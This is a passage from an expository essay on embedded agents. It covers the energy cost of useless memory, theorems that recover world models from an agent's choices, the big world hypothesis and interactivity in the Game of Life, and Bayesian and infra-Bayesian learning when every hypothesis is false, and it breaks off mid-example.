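### Why useless memories waste energy

Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase a bit is the same whatever the bit recorded. In *The thermodynamics of prediction*, Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012) found a further energy loss that depends on whether a memory helps to predict what happens next.

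They consider a memory in state $s_t$ and an outside signal $x_t$ that acts on it. The energy of the memory depends on both. When the signal changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, the memory at first stays as it was, and the change does work on it. The memory then adjusts to the new signal and exchanges heat with its surroundings. The derivation uses two quantities:

- $I_{\text{mem}} = I(s_t; x_t)$ is the information that the memory holds about the present signal.
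- $I_{\text{pred}} = I(s_t; x_{t+1})$ is the information that it holds about the next signal.

Some of the work is recoverable. The memory's free energy is the most work that someone who knows the signal could get back out of it. This equals its average energy minus $kT \ln 2$ times $H(s \mid x)$, the uncertainty about the memory's state, in bits, for someone who knows the signal. The memory does not move while the signal changes, so its average energy rises by exactly the work done. The unrecoverable part of the work is therefore

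$$W_{\text{diss}} = kT \ln 2\,\big[H(s_t \mid x_{t+1}) - H(s_t \mid x_t)\big].$$

Since $H(s_t)$ is the same before and after the signal changes, the difference in brackets is the mutual information that the memory loses, and the equation becomes

$$W_{\text{diss}} = kT \ln 2\,(I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}).$$

The wasted energy is proportional to the part of the memory that does not help predict the next signal, which Still and colleagues call "useless nostalgia".

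Suppose a memory copies the last symbol of the golden mean process. It holds 0.918 bits about the present symbol but only 0.252 bits about the next one, so it wastes 0.667 bits per step. At 300 kelvin, this waste dissipates at least $1.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per step. The same memory does better or worse with other sources, and the figures below, in bits per step, compare them.

| Source | Held about the present symbol | Held about the next symbol | Wasted |
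|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Golden mean process | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Even process | 0.918 | 0.044 | 0.874 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a fair coin, the agent could avoid the waste by remembering nothing, but forgetting the last symbol of the golden mean process would make its predictions worse, because that symbol is the causal state. Even the smallest memory that allows the best possible predictions of this process wastes 0.667 bits per step.

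The equation covers only the energy lost at the moment the signal changes, and more is usually lost as the memory adjusts. Suppose the copying memory has $10kT$ more energy when it doesn't match the current symbol. The symbol changes in two steps out of three, so the average work is about $6.7kT$ per step, all of which ends up as heat. The useless information accounts for only $0.46kT$ of that.

The result holds however far the memory is from equilibrium, but it assumes that the surroundings have a constant temperature and that the memory starts in equilibrium with them. It also assumes that the memory's next state depends only on its current state and the signal, and its quantities are averages over many runs. The most important assumption for an agent is that the memory has no effect on the signal. This describes a thermometer better than a robot, because a robot's actions change what it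 observes next.

The definition of usefulness is also narrow, because it counts only information about the next step. If a signal repeats every ten steps and is otherwise random, a memory of the present symbol does not help predict the next one, so it counts as waste when the signal changes, even though it would allow a perfect prediction of the symbol nine steps after that.

### How far brains and computers are above the minimum

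Real brains and computers use millions of times more energy than these minimums. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) write in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* that the human brain uses about 20% of the energy in a person's food, and that half of this goes to the cortex. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, that gives the cortex about 10 watts. If each of the $5 \times 10^{13}$ connections in Cherniak's estimate erased one bit ten times a second, the cortex would be using more than six million times the minimum set by Landauer's bound, which is 1.5 millionths of a watt.

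The figures for single cells are similar. Cells get most of their energy from a molecule called ATP, and one ATP molecule releases enough to erase about 28 bits at Landauer's bound. Padamsey and colleagues calculated that a neuron in a mouse's visual cortex uses about 490 million ATP molecules a second just to maintain its resting voltage. At the bound, that energy could erase about 14 billion bits a second.

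An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training neural networks, draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, each operation takes about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules. Combining two 16-bit numbers into one erases 16 bits, so the chip uses about 15 million times the minimum energy that Landauer's limit sets for erasing them at room temperature.

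Both comparisons are rough. Nobody knows how many bits a connection in the brain erases, and counting every switch inside the chip would make its ratio much smaller. Still, both the brain and the chip use far more energy than the minimum set by physics. Some theories of choice subtract a penalty for thinking from the value of a decision. For today's hardware, that penalty would have to be measured, because Landauer's bound is far too low to serve as an estimate.

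### Visual precision in underfed mice

If precise information takes a lot of energy, a brain that is short of energy might process information less precisely. Padamsey and colleagues tested this in adult male mice. One group ate freely, while the other got less food for two to three weeks, until its weight had fallen to 85% of normal. All the mice ate their fill before the recordings, so the experiment measured the effects of a long shortage rather than immediate hunger. They recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched natural scenes or moving stripes.

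In the underfed mice, the currents that excite the neurons were 29% smaller and took 29% less energy to reverse. Such currents account for about 57% of the energy that this kind of brain tissue uses for electrical signals, so the total energy used for signalling fell by roughly 17%. The neurons fired as often as before because their resting voltage had moved closer to the level at which they fire and their electrical resistance had risen by 22%.

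These adjustments also made neurons more likely to fire in response to random voltage fluctuations. Each neuron in this area responds most strongly to stripes at a certain angle, and in the underfed mice, neurons responded to a 32% wider range of angles.

The underfed mice did worse only at fine distinctions. A program that tried to identify scenes from the neurons' activity distinguished very different places equally well in both groups, but did worse with the underfed mice when the scenes came from the same place. The researchers also trained 13 control mice and 15 underfed mice to escape a water maze by swimming towards one striped pattern and avoiding another. The underfed mice did worse when the patterns differed by 7.5 degrees, but the groups did not differ significantly at 10 degrees or at 5 degrees, the hardest test.

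The underfed mice had low levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Ten days of extra leptin restored their neurons' normal precision, even though their food was still restricted. This suggests that the cortex was responding to a signal about the body's reserves and had not simply run out of fuel.

The effect may be largely limited to males. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the measurements in female mice that had lost the same share of their weight. The rate of energy use in the visual cortex during viewing fell by 12%, compared with 24% in males, and the neurons' selectivity for angle fell by 13%, compared with 27%. Neither change in the females was statistically significant, and their leptin had not fallen significantly. The experiment could not rule out a smaller effect in females.

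## How much of its world must an agent model to act well?

An agent saves memory and energy by leaving things out of its model. A thermostat keeps a house warm while representing almost nothing about the house. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that machines could behave intelligently by reacting to what they sense, without learning explicit representations of the world. Whether an agent can succeed this way depends on what it has to achieve.

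### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the oldest theorem on the subject, which seems to contradict Brooks. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator reacts to a system's state to keep some outcome steady. For example, a motor might move a blind as the sky changes, to keep the light in a room constant.

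Here "steady" means the outcome has low entropy. Suppose the motor sometimes opens the blind fully and sometimes halfway under a grey sky, letting in different amounts of light. Always using the position that produces the more common light level would make the light more predictable. Random choice therefore doesn't help a regulator minimize entropy, so its action can be a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby interpreted that function as a model of the system.

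According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows only that such a regulator acts deterministically, and only under several strong assumptions. Such a regulator may take the same action in every state. For example, if the room has to be dark, the motor should keep the blind shut in all weather. A blind that never moves would then count as a model of the sky, even though nobody could use it to predict rain.

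### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about models that do make predictions. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and always sees which state it is in. A world model is an estimate of every $P_{ss'}(a)$.

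A simple goal for the agent is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either immediately, on the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth $n$ is the number of simple goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

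The theorem assumes that the agent is competent but nothing about how it works inside. Competent here means that for every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate, a measure of regret. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

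Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the robot pushes it. An investigator who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the robot goals and watching its first move. Each goal offers two alternatives, and both involve pushing the door ten times. The robot succeeds at the first if the door opens at most $r$ times, and at the second if it opens more than $r$ times. The alternatives require different first moves, so the investigator can see which one the robot is attempting.

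| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

A perfect robot switches at $r = 7$, so the investigator estimates the probability as 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must switch there too, because the worse choice at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by more than a quarter. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose wrongly at 6 or at 7, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The investigator repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

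Let $p$ be the true probability of one such transition and $\hat{p}$ the investigator's estimate of it. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never larger than

$$|\hat{p} - p|_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

When the true probability is 1/2, a perfect agent's choices at depth 101 give an estimate within 0.071 of it. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs to achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet the estimate from its choices is still within 0.23 at depth 101 and within 0.023 at depth 10,001. So even an agent that usually fails must have a good model if it meets this standard on very long goals.

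The agent can be ignorant of rare events. If an event happens one time in a hundred, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the event's probability, so the agent may not need to know that the event can happen at all.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. A thermostat is closer to this case than to the robot. An agent with only immediate goals has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at goals it must reach on the next step.

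They also tested the method on agents that violate its assumptions. They trained agents on records of random moves in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals of each depth tested, so the guaranteed bound on the error was uninformative. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$.

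The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with one. It also describes a dualistic agent. The contrapositive is more useful for an embedded agent. If the agent doesn't have room for an accurate model of some domain, it must do much worse than the best possible agent at some long goals in that domain.

### Random choices and hidden states

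Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that only fairly incompetent agents can avoid learning the probabilities by choosing at random. When an agent chooses at random, the investigator looks at which first move is more likely. The proof requires a failure rate below 1/2, because a robot that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best robot and would reveal nothing about the probabilities. Below that rate, the error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, although the bound is looser than for a deterministic agent.

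Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to them. The goals have no deadline, so a robot can wander at random until it eventually finds the door and pushes it ten times. Its only real decision is the first move, so it needs to know how often the door opens but not where it is.

The result depends on defining goals in terms of the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals were defined in terms of observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Rewarding speed might also make the theorem false. The extension is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the claim that agents with poor senses need good models.

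A third result is that much simpler goals are enough. The original proof uses goals that can be met in an enormous number of ways. For example, seven openings in ten pushes can occur in 120 different orders. Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal. Suppose another door opens 20% of the time. A perfect robot would rather bet on seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) than on one opening, but would rather bet on one opening than on eight failures in a row (a 17% chance). Those two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.188 and 0.204. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, faster than in the original theorem.

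### A finite model for an agent with fixed habits

An agent asked to pursue many different goals has to know what would happen if it took actions it doesn't normally take. A model that covers only its usual behaviour can be far smaller. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the broader model has infinite size and the smaller one has size six.

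Imagine a coin in a closed box. The agent can shake the box, which tosses the coin, or leave it alone. After either action a sensor reports heads or tails, and one report in ten is wrong. (The paper allows any error rate between zero and one half.)

After a shake, one report of heads gives odds of 9 to 1 that the coin shows heads. If the agent leaves the box alone, a second report of heads raises the odds to 81 to 1 and a third to 729 to 1, while each report of tails divides them by nine. The chance that the next report will be heads rises from 82% after the first report of heads to 89.0% after the second and 89.9% after the third, and it keeps getting closer to 90% without reaching it. Causal states are groups of histories that lead to the same forecast, so a model that covers every possible series of actions has infinitely many of them.

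Now suppose the agent repeats a fixed routine. It shakes the box, leaves it alone once, and leaves it alone once more if the second report is heads. It never leaves the box alone more than twice in a row, so only five situations can arise.

| Next action | Probability that the coin now shows heads | Chance that the next report is heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shake | makes no difference | 50% |
| Leave alone, first time | 90% | 82% |
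| Leave alone, first time | 10% | 18% |
| Leave alone, second time | 98.8% | 89% |
| Leave alone, second time | 50% | 50% |

Three states are enough to describe the agent's routine, and five are enough to describe the agent and the box together. A model of the box that covers only the actions the agent actually takes has six, because one extra state marks all other actions as unsupported. Baltieri and colleagues call this a support-restricted model and prove that it has at most one more state than the model of the agent and environment together.

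The smaller, six-state model can't predict what would happen if the agent left the box alone three times, so it doesn't help the agent decide whether to change its routine. A general agent of the kind that Richens and colleagues describe needs to make such decisions. The agent in the example also has no goal, so the example doesn't show that a restricted model is enough to act well. The infinite model is less demanding than it sounds, because an agent using it only has to count how many more reports of heads than tails it has seen since the last shake, and it could cap that count at some large number with little loss of accuracy.

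### The big world hypothesis and tracking

In all these results the environment follows fixed probabilities, so an agent that knew them could stop learning. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, that the world is bigger than the agent. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues explain that an agent in a big world may not have the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep updating an approximate one as new experience arrives. Sutton and others called this continual updating "tracking" in 2007.

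Tracking can pay off even if the world's rules never change. Suppose a light is on for 100 seconds and then off for 100 seconds, over and over. An agent with eight bits of memory can count its way through the 200-second cycle and predict every change. A smaller agent might keep only an estimate $m$ of whether the light will be on, and after each second move it towards what it saw:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(x - m),$$

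where $x$ is 1 if the light was on and 0 if it was off. The agent predicts "on" when $m$ is at least 1/2.

If the step size $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of seconds so far, then $m$ is the average of everything the agent has seen. It settles at 1/2, and the agent's predictions are right half the time. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.9, $m$ never settles, and the agent is wrong only in the first second after each change, so it is right 99% of the time.

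The larger agent doesn't need to track, because the cycle fits in its memory. Supporting the hypothesis in general would require a world in which every agent is too small, however much memory it has. Researchers have usually created this situation artificially by limiting what an agent can store or compute. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary and make it hard to study what an agent gains from more capacity. They wanted the limit to follow from the agent being part of its world.

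### Agents built inside the Game of Life

The world they define is a universal-local environment. It is universal because it can run any program, and local because each small piece changes by the same rule, based only on its immediate surroundings. Their example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an infinite grid of black and white cells. A black cell stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. All other cells become or stay white.

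To predict one cell a step ahead, an agent has to know the states of that cell and its eight neighbours, nine cells in all. To predict it two steps ahead, the agent has to know 25 cells, and for ten steps, 441. The further ahead an agent wants to predict exactly, the more of the grid it has to represent.

An agent in this world is an embedded automaton, a machine made of a finite group of cells. Some of the cells hold its input $x$, some its output $y$ and some its internal state $\theta$. The grid's own dynamics produce the output, $y = \pi(x;\theta)$, and update the internal state, $\theta' = u(x;\theta)$.

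Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy differed from Alexei partly because she had no well-defined input and output channels. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded automaton can have them if its input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect its internal state during one update, which may last several steps of the grid. From the inside, such an automaton is in the same position as an ordinary agent that sees only part of its environment.

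The size of the machine's internal state still limits what it can do. A ten-cell machine has 1,024 possible states, so if its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. It can't produce a pattern with a longer period. Twenty cells raise the limit to about a million steps, but the grid is infinite, so the machine is too small for some behaviour. It also can't sense or act on arbitrarily small parts of the grid, and it may run more slowly than the grid does.

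### Interactivity

A finite agent in an infinite world doesn't necessarily have to keep learning. The ten-cell machine might have a simple task that it can master once and for all. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give their agents a particular objective, which they call interactivity. It compares how hard the agent's future behaviour is to describe with and without knowledge of its past:

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(\text{next } T \text{ steps}) - K(\text{next } T \text{ steps} \mid \text{past}).$$

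Here behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the behaviour, and in the second term the program gets the past as input.

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because its future is easy to describe with or without knowing its past. An agent that behaves randomly also scores close to zero, because knowing its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest score an agent can reach lies between two limits that both rise in proportion to its capacity. More memory always allows a higher score.

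No program can compute $K$ in general, so they replace it with the agent's own prediction errors. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its future inputs and outputs. Two copies of the predictor face the same stretch of behaviour. One is frozen, while the other keeps learning. The score is

$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T = \sum_{k}\left(e_{k,\text{frozen}}^2 - e_{k,\text{learning}}^2\right),$$

where $e_k$ is each copy's error at step $k$. If the frozen copy's squared errors add up to 29 and the learning copy's to 6, the agent scores 23. To do well, it has to keep behaving in ways that it can't predict yet but can quickly learn to predict.

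The main theorem states that an agent with this objective is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. Most of the proof of the second part is short. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, stops changing, the predictor can settle on a fixed forecast, and further learning then no longer reduces its errors.

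The theorem therefore depends much more on the objective than on the size of the world. The score measures how much learning helps, so an agent that doesn't learn scores zero. An agent that only has to keep a lamp lit, in a world where the switch always works, loses nothing by settling. The theorem shows that there is at least one objective for which agents of every size should never settle. It does not show whether the same is true of ordinary goals, such as predicting the weather or earning a reward.

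The automata version of the proof has another weakness, because it takes "stops learning" to mean that the internal state never changes again. Suppose a machine stores 1,000 random bits and plays them in a loop. Describing its next 1,000 outputs takes about 1,000 bits without a record of its past, but only a short program with one. Its interactivity, as originally defined, is therefore about 1,000 bits, close to the most its memory allows. The machine never learns anything in the usual sense, and it counts as a learner only because its place in the loop keeps changing. The small agent that watches the light is similar, since it updates its estimate by a rule that never changes.

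### Linear networks kept adapting and ReLU networks did not

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can sustain their interactivity. There was no outside environment, so the agent saw only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chose the next one. The predictor was linear, and the agent adjusted its policy at every step by simulating its next ten actions.

One experiment compared two kinds of policy network. A ReLU network sets negative values to zero between its layers, which lets it represent complicated functions. A deep linear network leaves this step out, so its layers combine into a single linear function, however many there are. The deep linear network did better. Its actions followed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could track for a short time and a linear predictor that kept learning could track indefinitely. The ReLU network's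 score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

Making the linear network wider raised its score slightly, while making it deeper raised it a lot. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the extra layers let the network change its function more quickly. Adding layers to a linear network doesn't let it represent more complicated functions, so that can't explain the improvement.

The networks had at most four layers, but training them through ten simulated actions made them behave like networks with up to forty. Training of this kind is often unstable, which the researchers say could partly explain why the ReLU networks failed.

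They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a certain level of interactivity could learn any behaviour that requires no more than that, including behaviour that earns ordinary rewards. If so, interactivity would be a useful test for agents with ordinary goals too. An experiment in which the agent observes only its own actions can't settle whether they are right.

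## What can an agent learn when none of its hypotheses is true?

The agent that drew a coin from the drawer in the first section knew before its first toss that the coin was either fair or two-headed. Realizability is the general form of that assumption. It holds if the agent's prior (the probabilities it starts with) gives the true world any probability above zero. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showing that if realizability holds and the agent keeps to the same policy, its predictions eventually match the true probabilities of what it will observe.

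An agent smaller than its world usually can't assume that one of its hypotheses is true. To apply Bayes' law, it has to work out how probable each hypothesis makes each observation, so its hypotheses must be simple enough for it to compute. Even if it could store an exact description of its world, it usually couldn't work out what that description predicts.

One reader of Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes identify a true hypothesis that it can't compute. Suppose a machine takes a list of who knows whom and returns either the size of the largest group who all know each other or the size of the largest group of mutual strangers. Both are extremely hard to compute for a large crowd. But the agent can find out which one the machine returns by entering a list of 100 people who all know each other, because the answer will be 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replied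 under the essay that such cases are contrived. It is very unlikely that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn from and that also includes an exact description of the universe.

### Predicting nearly as well as the best hypothesis

Bayes' law still provides a guarantee about the agent's predictions when every hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant suggest treating the hypotheses as experts and their probabilities as the agent's trust in them. The agent's forecast is then the average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by trust.

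A common way to score a forecaster is by the probability $p$ it gave to what actually happened. The loss is $\log_2(1/p)$, so a forecaster that gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits. The agent's probability for a whole sequence of evidence $e$ is the sum of $P(h)\,P(e \mid h)$ over all its hypotheses. That sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every hypothesis $h$,

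$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(e)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{P(e \mid h)} + \log_2\frac{1}{P(h)}.$$

The left side is the agent's total loss and the first term on the right is the expert's. An agent that starts with equal trust in 1,024 experts therefore loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, however many forecasts it makes. The proof requires no assumption about where the evidence comes from.

Solomonoff induction gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so its total loss is at most $\ell$ bits more than that program's. For a 1,000-bit program, the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per forecast over a million forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the method does not require the world to be computable, because in any world it predicts almost as well in the long run as any computable predictor.

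Realizability makes the guarantee much stronger. If an $\ell$-bit program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, then the total squared error in Solomonoff's probabilities over all time is, on average, at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell\ln 2$. For a 1,000-bit program this is about 347, so on average the forecast is off by 0.1 or more at most 34,700 times. Without realizability, the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as its best expert, which may predict badly.

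A reader of MIRI's essay on embedded world-models questioned whether even the first guarantee is useful to an embedded agent. The guarantee comes from averaging over all programs, which no program can do. Any average that a real agent can compute is one more program on the list. The reader compared the full average to the rule "consult every possible chess player and weight their moves by past results". A strong player may choose the same moves as this rule would, but isn't following it, even approximately. Another reader replied that an exhaustive search of chess is equally impractical, yet programs that search a few moves ahead play well. The objection also doesn't apply to a short list of experts, because an agent with time to run 1,024 predictors gets the full 10-bit guarantee.

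### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 2/3 or that it is 1/3, and gives each a probability of 1/2. A head is twice as likely under the first hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in its favour and each tail halves them. Once heads outnumber tails by ten, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, even though it is false.

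More evidence doesn't correct this. The surplus of heads over tails is equally likely to go up or down by one at every toss. This random walk is certain to reach any level in either direction eventually, so the agent will swing forever between being nearly sure of one hypothesis and nearly sure of the other. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 94% chance that it will be more than 99% sure of one of them.

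The agent's loss is within 1 bit of the better hypothesis's loss, as guaranteed, but it averages about 1,073 bits over 1,000 tosses. The agent would have done better on average by ignoring the tosses and keeping its original forecast of 1/2, which would lose exactly 1,000 bits.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that if observations are independent and follow one fixed law, then under fairly mild conditions the agent's probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The closest hypotheses are those with the smallest average loss in bits. If one hypothesis is closest, the agent settles on it. For a coin with a 51% chance of heads, the agent would eventually become sure that the chance is 2/3. For a fair coin the two hypotheses tie, since each loses 0.085 bits per toss more than the truth, and Berk's theorem does not imply that the agent will settle on either.

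Adding more hypotheses would help with the fair coin, but not with every sequence. In one of Gelb's examples, the agent starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. It then predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2), which is Laplace's rule. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast settles at 1/2, a reasonable approximation. The rule does worse if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the first seven tosses, the agent has seen five heads and forecasts heads with probability 2/3, just before eight tails in a row. It makes a similar mistake at the end of every run and takes longer to recover each time.

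Berk's theorem doesn't apply here, because the sequence has no stable frequency of heads. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor reports that the best result a literature search found for Bayesian inference without realizability was a theorem by Cosma Shalizi. Shalizi's theorem assumes that the world is ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run averages settle down.

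Swinging for ever is one of five failures that Demski and Garrabrant list. Another is poor calibration, as when the agent with the fair coin forecasts heads at 2/3 but heads comes up only half the time. The agent's estimates of averages can also be wrong by any amount. If heads paid \$6 million, the same forecast would make it misjudge the average payment by \$1 million. An agent can also be wrong about hidden causes, like a doctor who has never heard of allergies and becomes certain that a patient who sneezes every spring has a cold.

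The last failure is mistaking what causes what. Suppose an agent notices that storms follow low barometer readings but has no hypothesis that involves air pressure. It may conclude that low readings cause storms, though its forecasts can still be excellent.

### Slower updating

Some statisticians deal with false hypotheses by making the agent learn more slowly. In tempered updating, the agent raises the probability of the evidence to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

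$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h).$$

With $\eta = 1/2$, ten surplus heads give odds of 32 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. This only delays the problem, because the surplus will eventually reach twenty, and the odds will then be 1,024 to 1. If $\eta$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tosses, the odds usually stay moderate. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads gives odds of only 2 to 1, and the agent assigns heads a probability of 0.56.

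Tempering slows learning when a hypothesis is true. If the coin lands heads two times in three, 900 tosses produce about 300 more heads than tails. Ordinary updating would give odds of $2^{300}$ to 1, while the tempered agent gets to 1,024 to 1, which is enough for most purposes.

The agent doesn't know in advance how much to slow down. Peter Grünwald's "safe Bayesian" method of 2012 chooses $\eta$ from the data, picking the value that would have best predicted each observation from the earlier ones. In 2017 Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen tested it with a model that wrongly gave all measurements the same noise level. Ordinary Bayesian averaging produced needlessly complicated curves, which the safe method largely avoided. But tempering changes only how quickly the agent shifts its trust among the hypotheses it already has.

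### Good predictions and bad actions

The guarantee about predictions covers only what the agent observes under its current policy, but choosing well depends on what would happen if it acted differently. An agent that believes the barometer causes storms can forecast them just as accurately, but it might try to prevent one by holding the needle up. Gelb notes that even when realizability holds, an agent may keep false beliefs about what it would have observed under another policy. Someone who always walks to work by the north road can predict that road perfectly and never find out that the south road is quicker.

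AIXI, the agent that plans with Solomonoff's weights, has the same weakness. Demski and Garrabrant described two optimality results for its actions in 2019, and both assume realizability. If the environment is a random draw from Solomonoff's distribution, AIXI gets the highest expected reward, but this is almost true by definition. The other result applies to a modified AIXI that sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. This policy, a form of Thompson sampling, eventually does as well as possible in any environment that a program with access to random numbers could produce. It was unknown in 2019 whether AIXI acts well in other environments.

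AIXI can fail to learn even when the true environment is among its hypotheses. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI believe that any departure from some arbitrary policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as that policy earns a little reward, AIXI keeps following it and never tests the belief.

### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is the most developed theory of action without realizability. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, introduced it in 2020. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy argues that Bayesian agents assign probability 1 to the false claim that the world is easy to compute, because all their hypotheses are easy to compute. Her remedy is to let a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

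Her example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a definite probability to every bit, including the odd-numbered ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. Some distributions in the set make the odd-numbered bits all 1, some make them random, and some make them depend on problems that no computer can solve. The agent doesn't rank these distributions by likelihood.

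Such a set is called a credal set if it is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). For a single coin, the range of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45, endpoints included, is a credal set. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

An agent can't calculate an average over possibilities that have no probabilities, so it considers the worst member of each set. It still has ordinary prior weights $w_i$ for its different sets $C_i$, and it chooses the policy $\pi$ that achieves

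$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i w_i \,\min_{\mu \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

where $\mu$ is a member of the set and $\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$ is the average reward that $\pi$ would earn if $\mu$ were true. If each set has only one member, this is ordinary Bayesian choice. If the true world lies inside one of the sets, the agent can learn the regularity that defines the set and use it. This is still an assumption about the world, but a much weaker one than realizability. "Every even bit is 0" can be exactly right even if the agent could never describe the whole sequence.

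Gelb gives an example in which an agent does better by leaving something open. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is "yes" with a probability of 1/2. A predictor called Omega picks one of the questions and offers a bet on it, which pays \$1.10 for a right answer and costs \$1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian who thinks his chance of being right doesn't depend on Omega's choice, expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega knows the answers and how Bob will bet. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time Omega can pick one that he will get wrong, so Bob loses 47.5 cents on average.

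Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set that includes every way Omega might pick. Any bet loses under the worst member of the set, so she refuses to bet. Bob could also avoid losing if he had a hypothesis in which Omega's choice depends on his policy. Standard Bayesian hypotheses about an environment don't allow this, because the environment in them reacts only to actions the agent has taken.

### Updating a set without changing the plan

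The obvious way to learn from an observation is to apply Bayes' law to every distribution in the set. Diffractor shows why this fails with a small game. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- In COPY, the agent earns 1 if it names the side that is showing and 0 otherwise.
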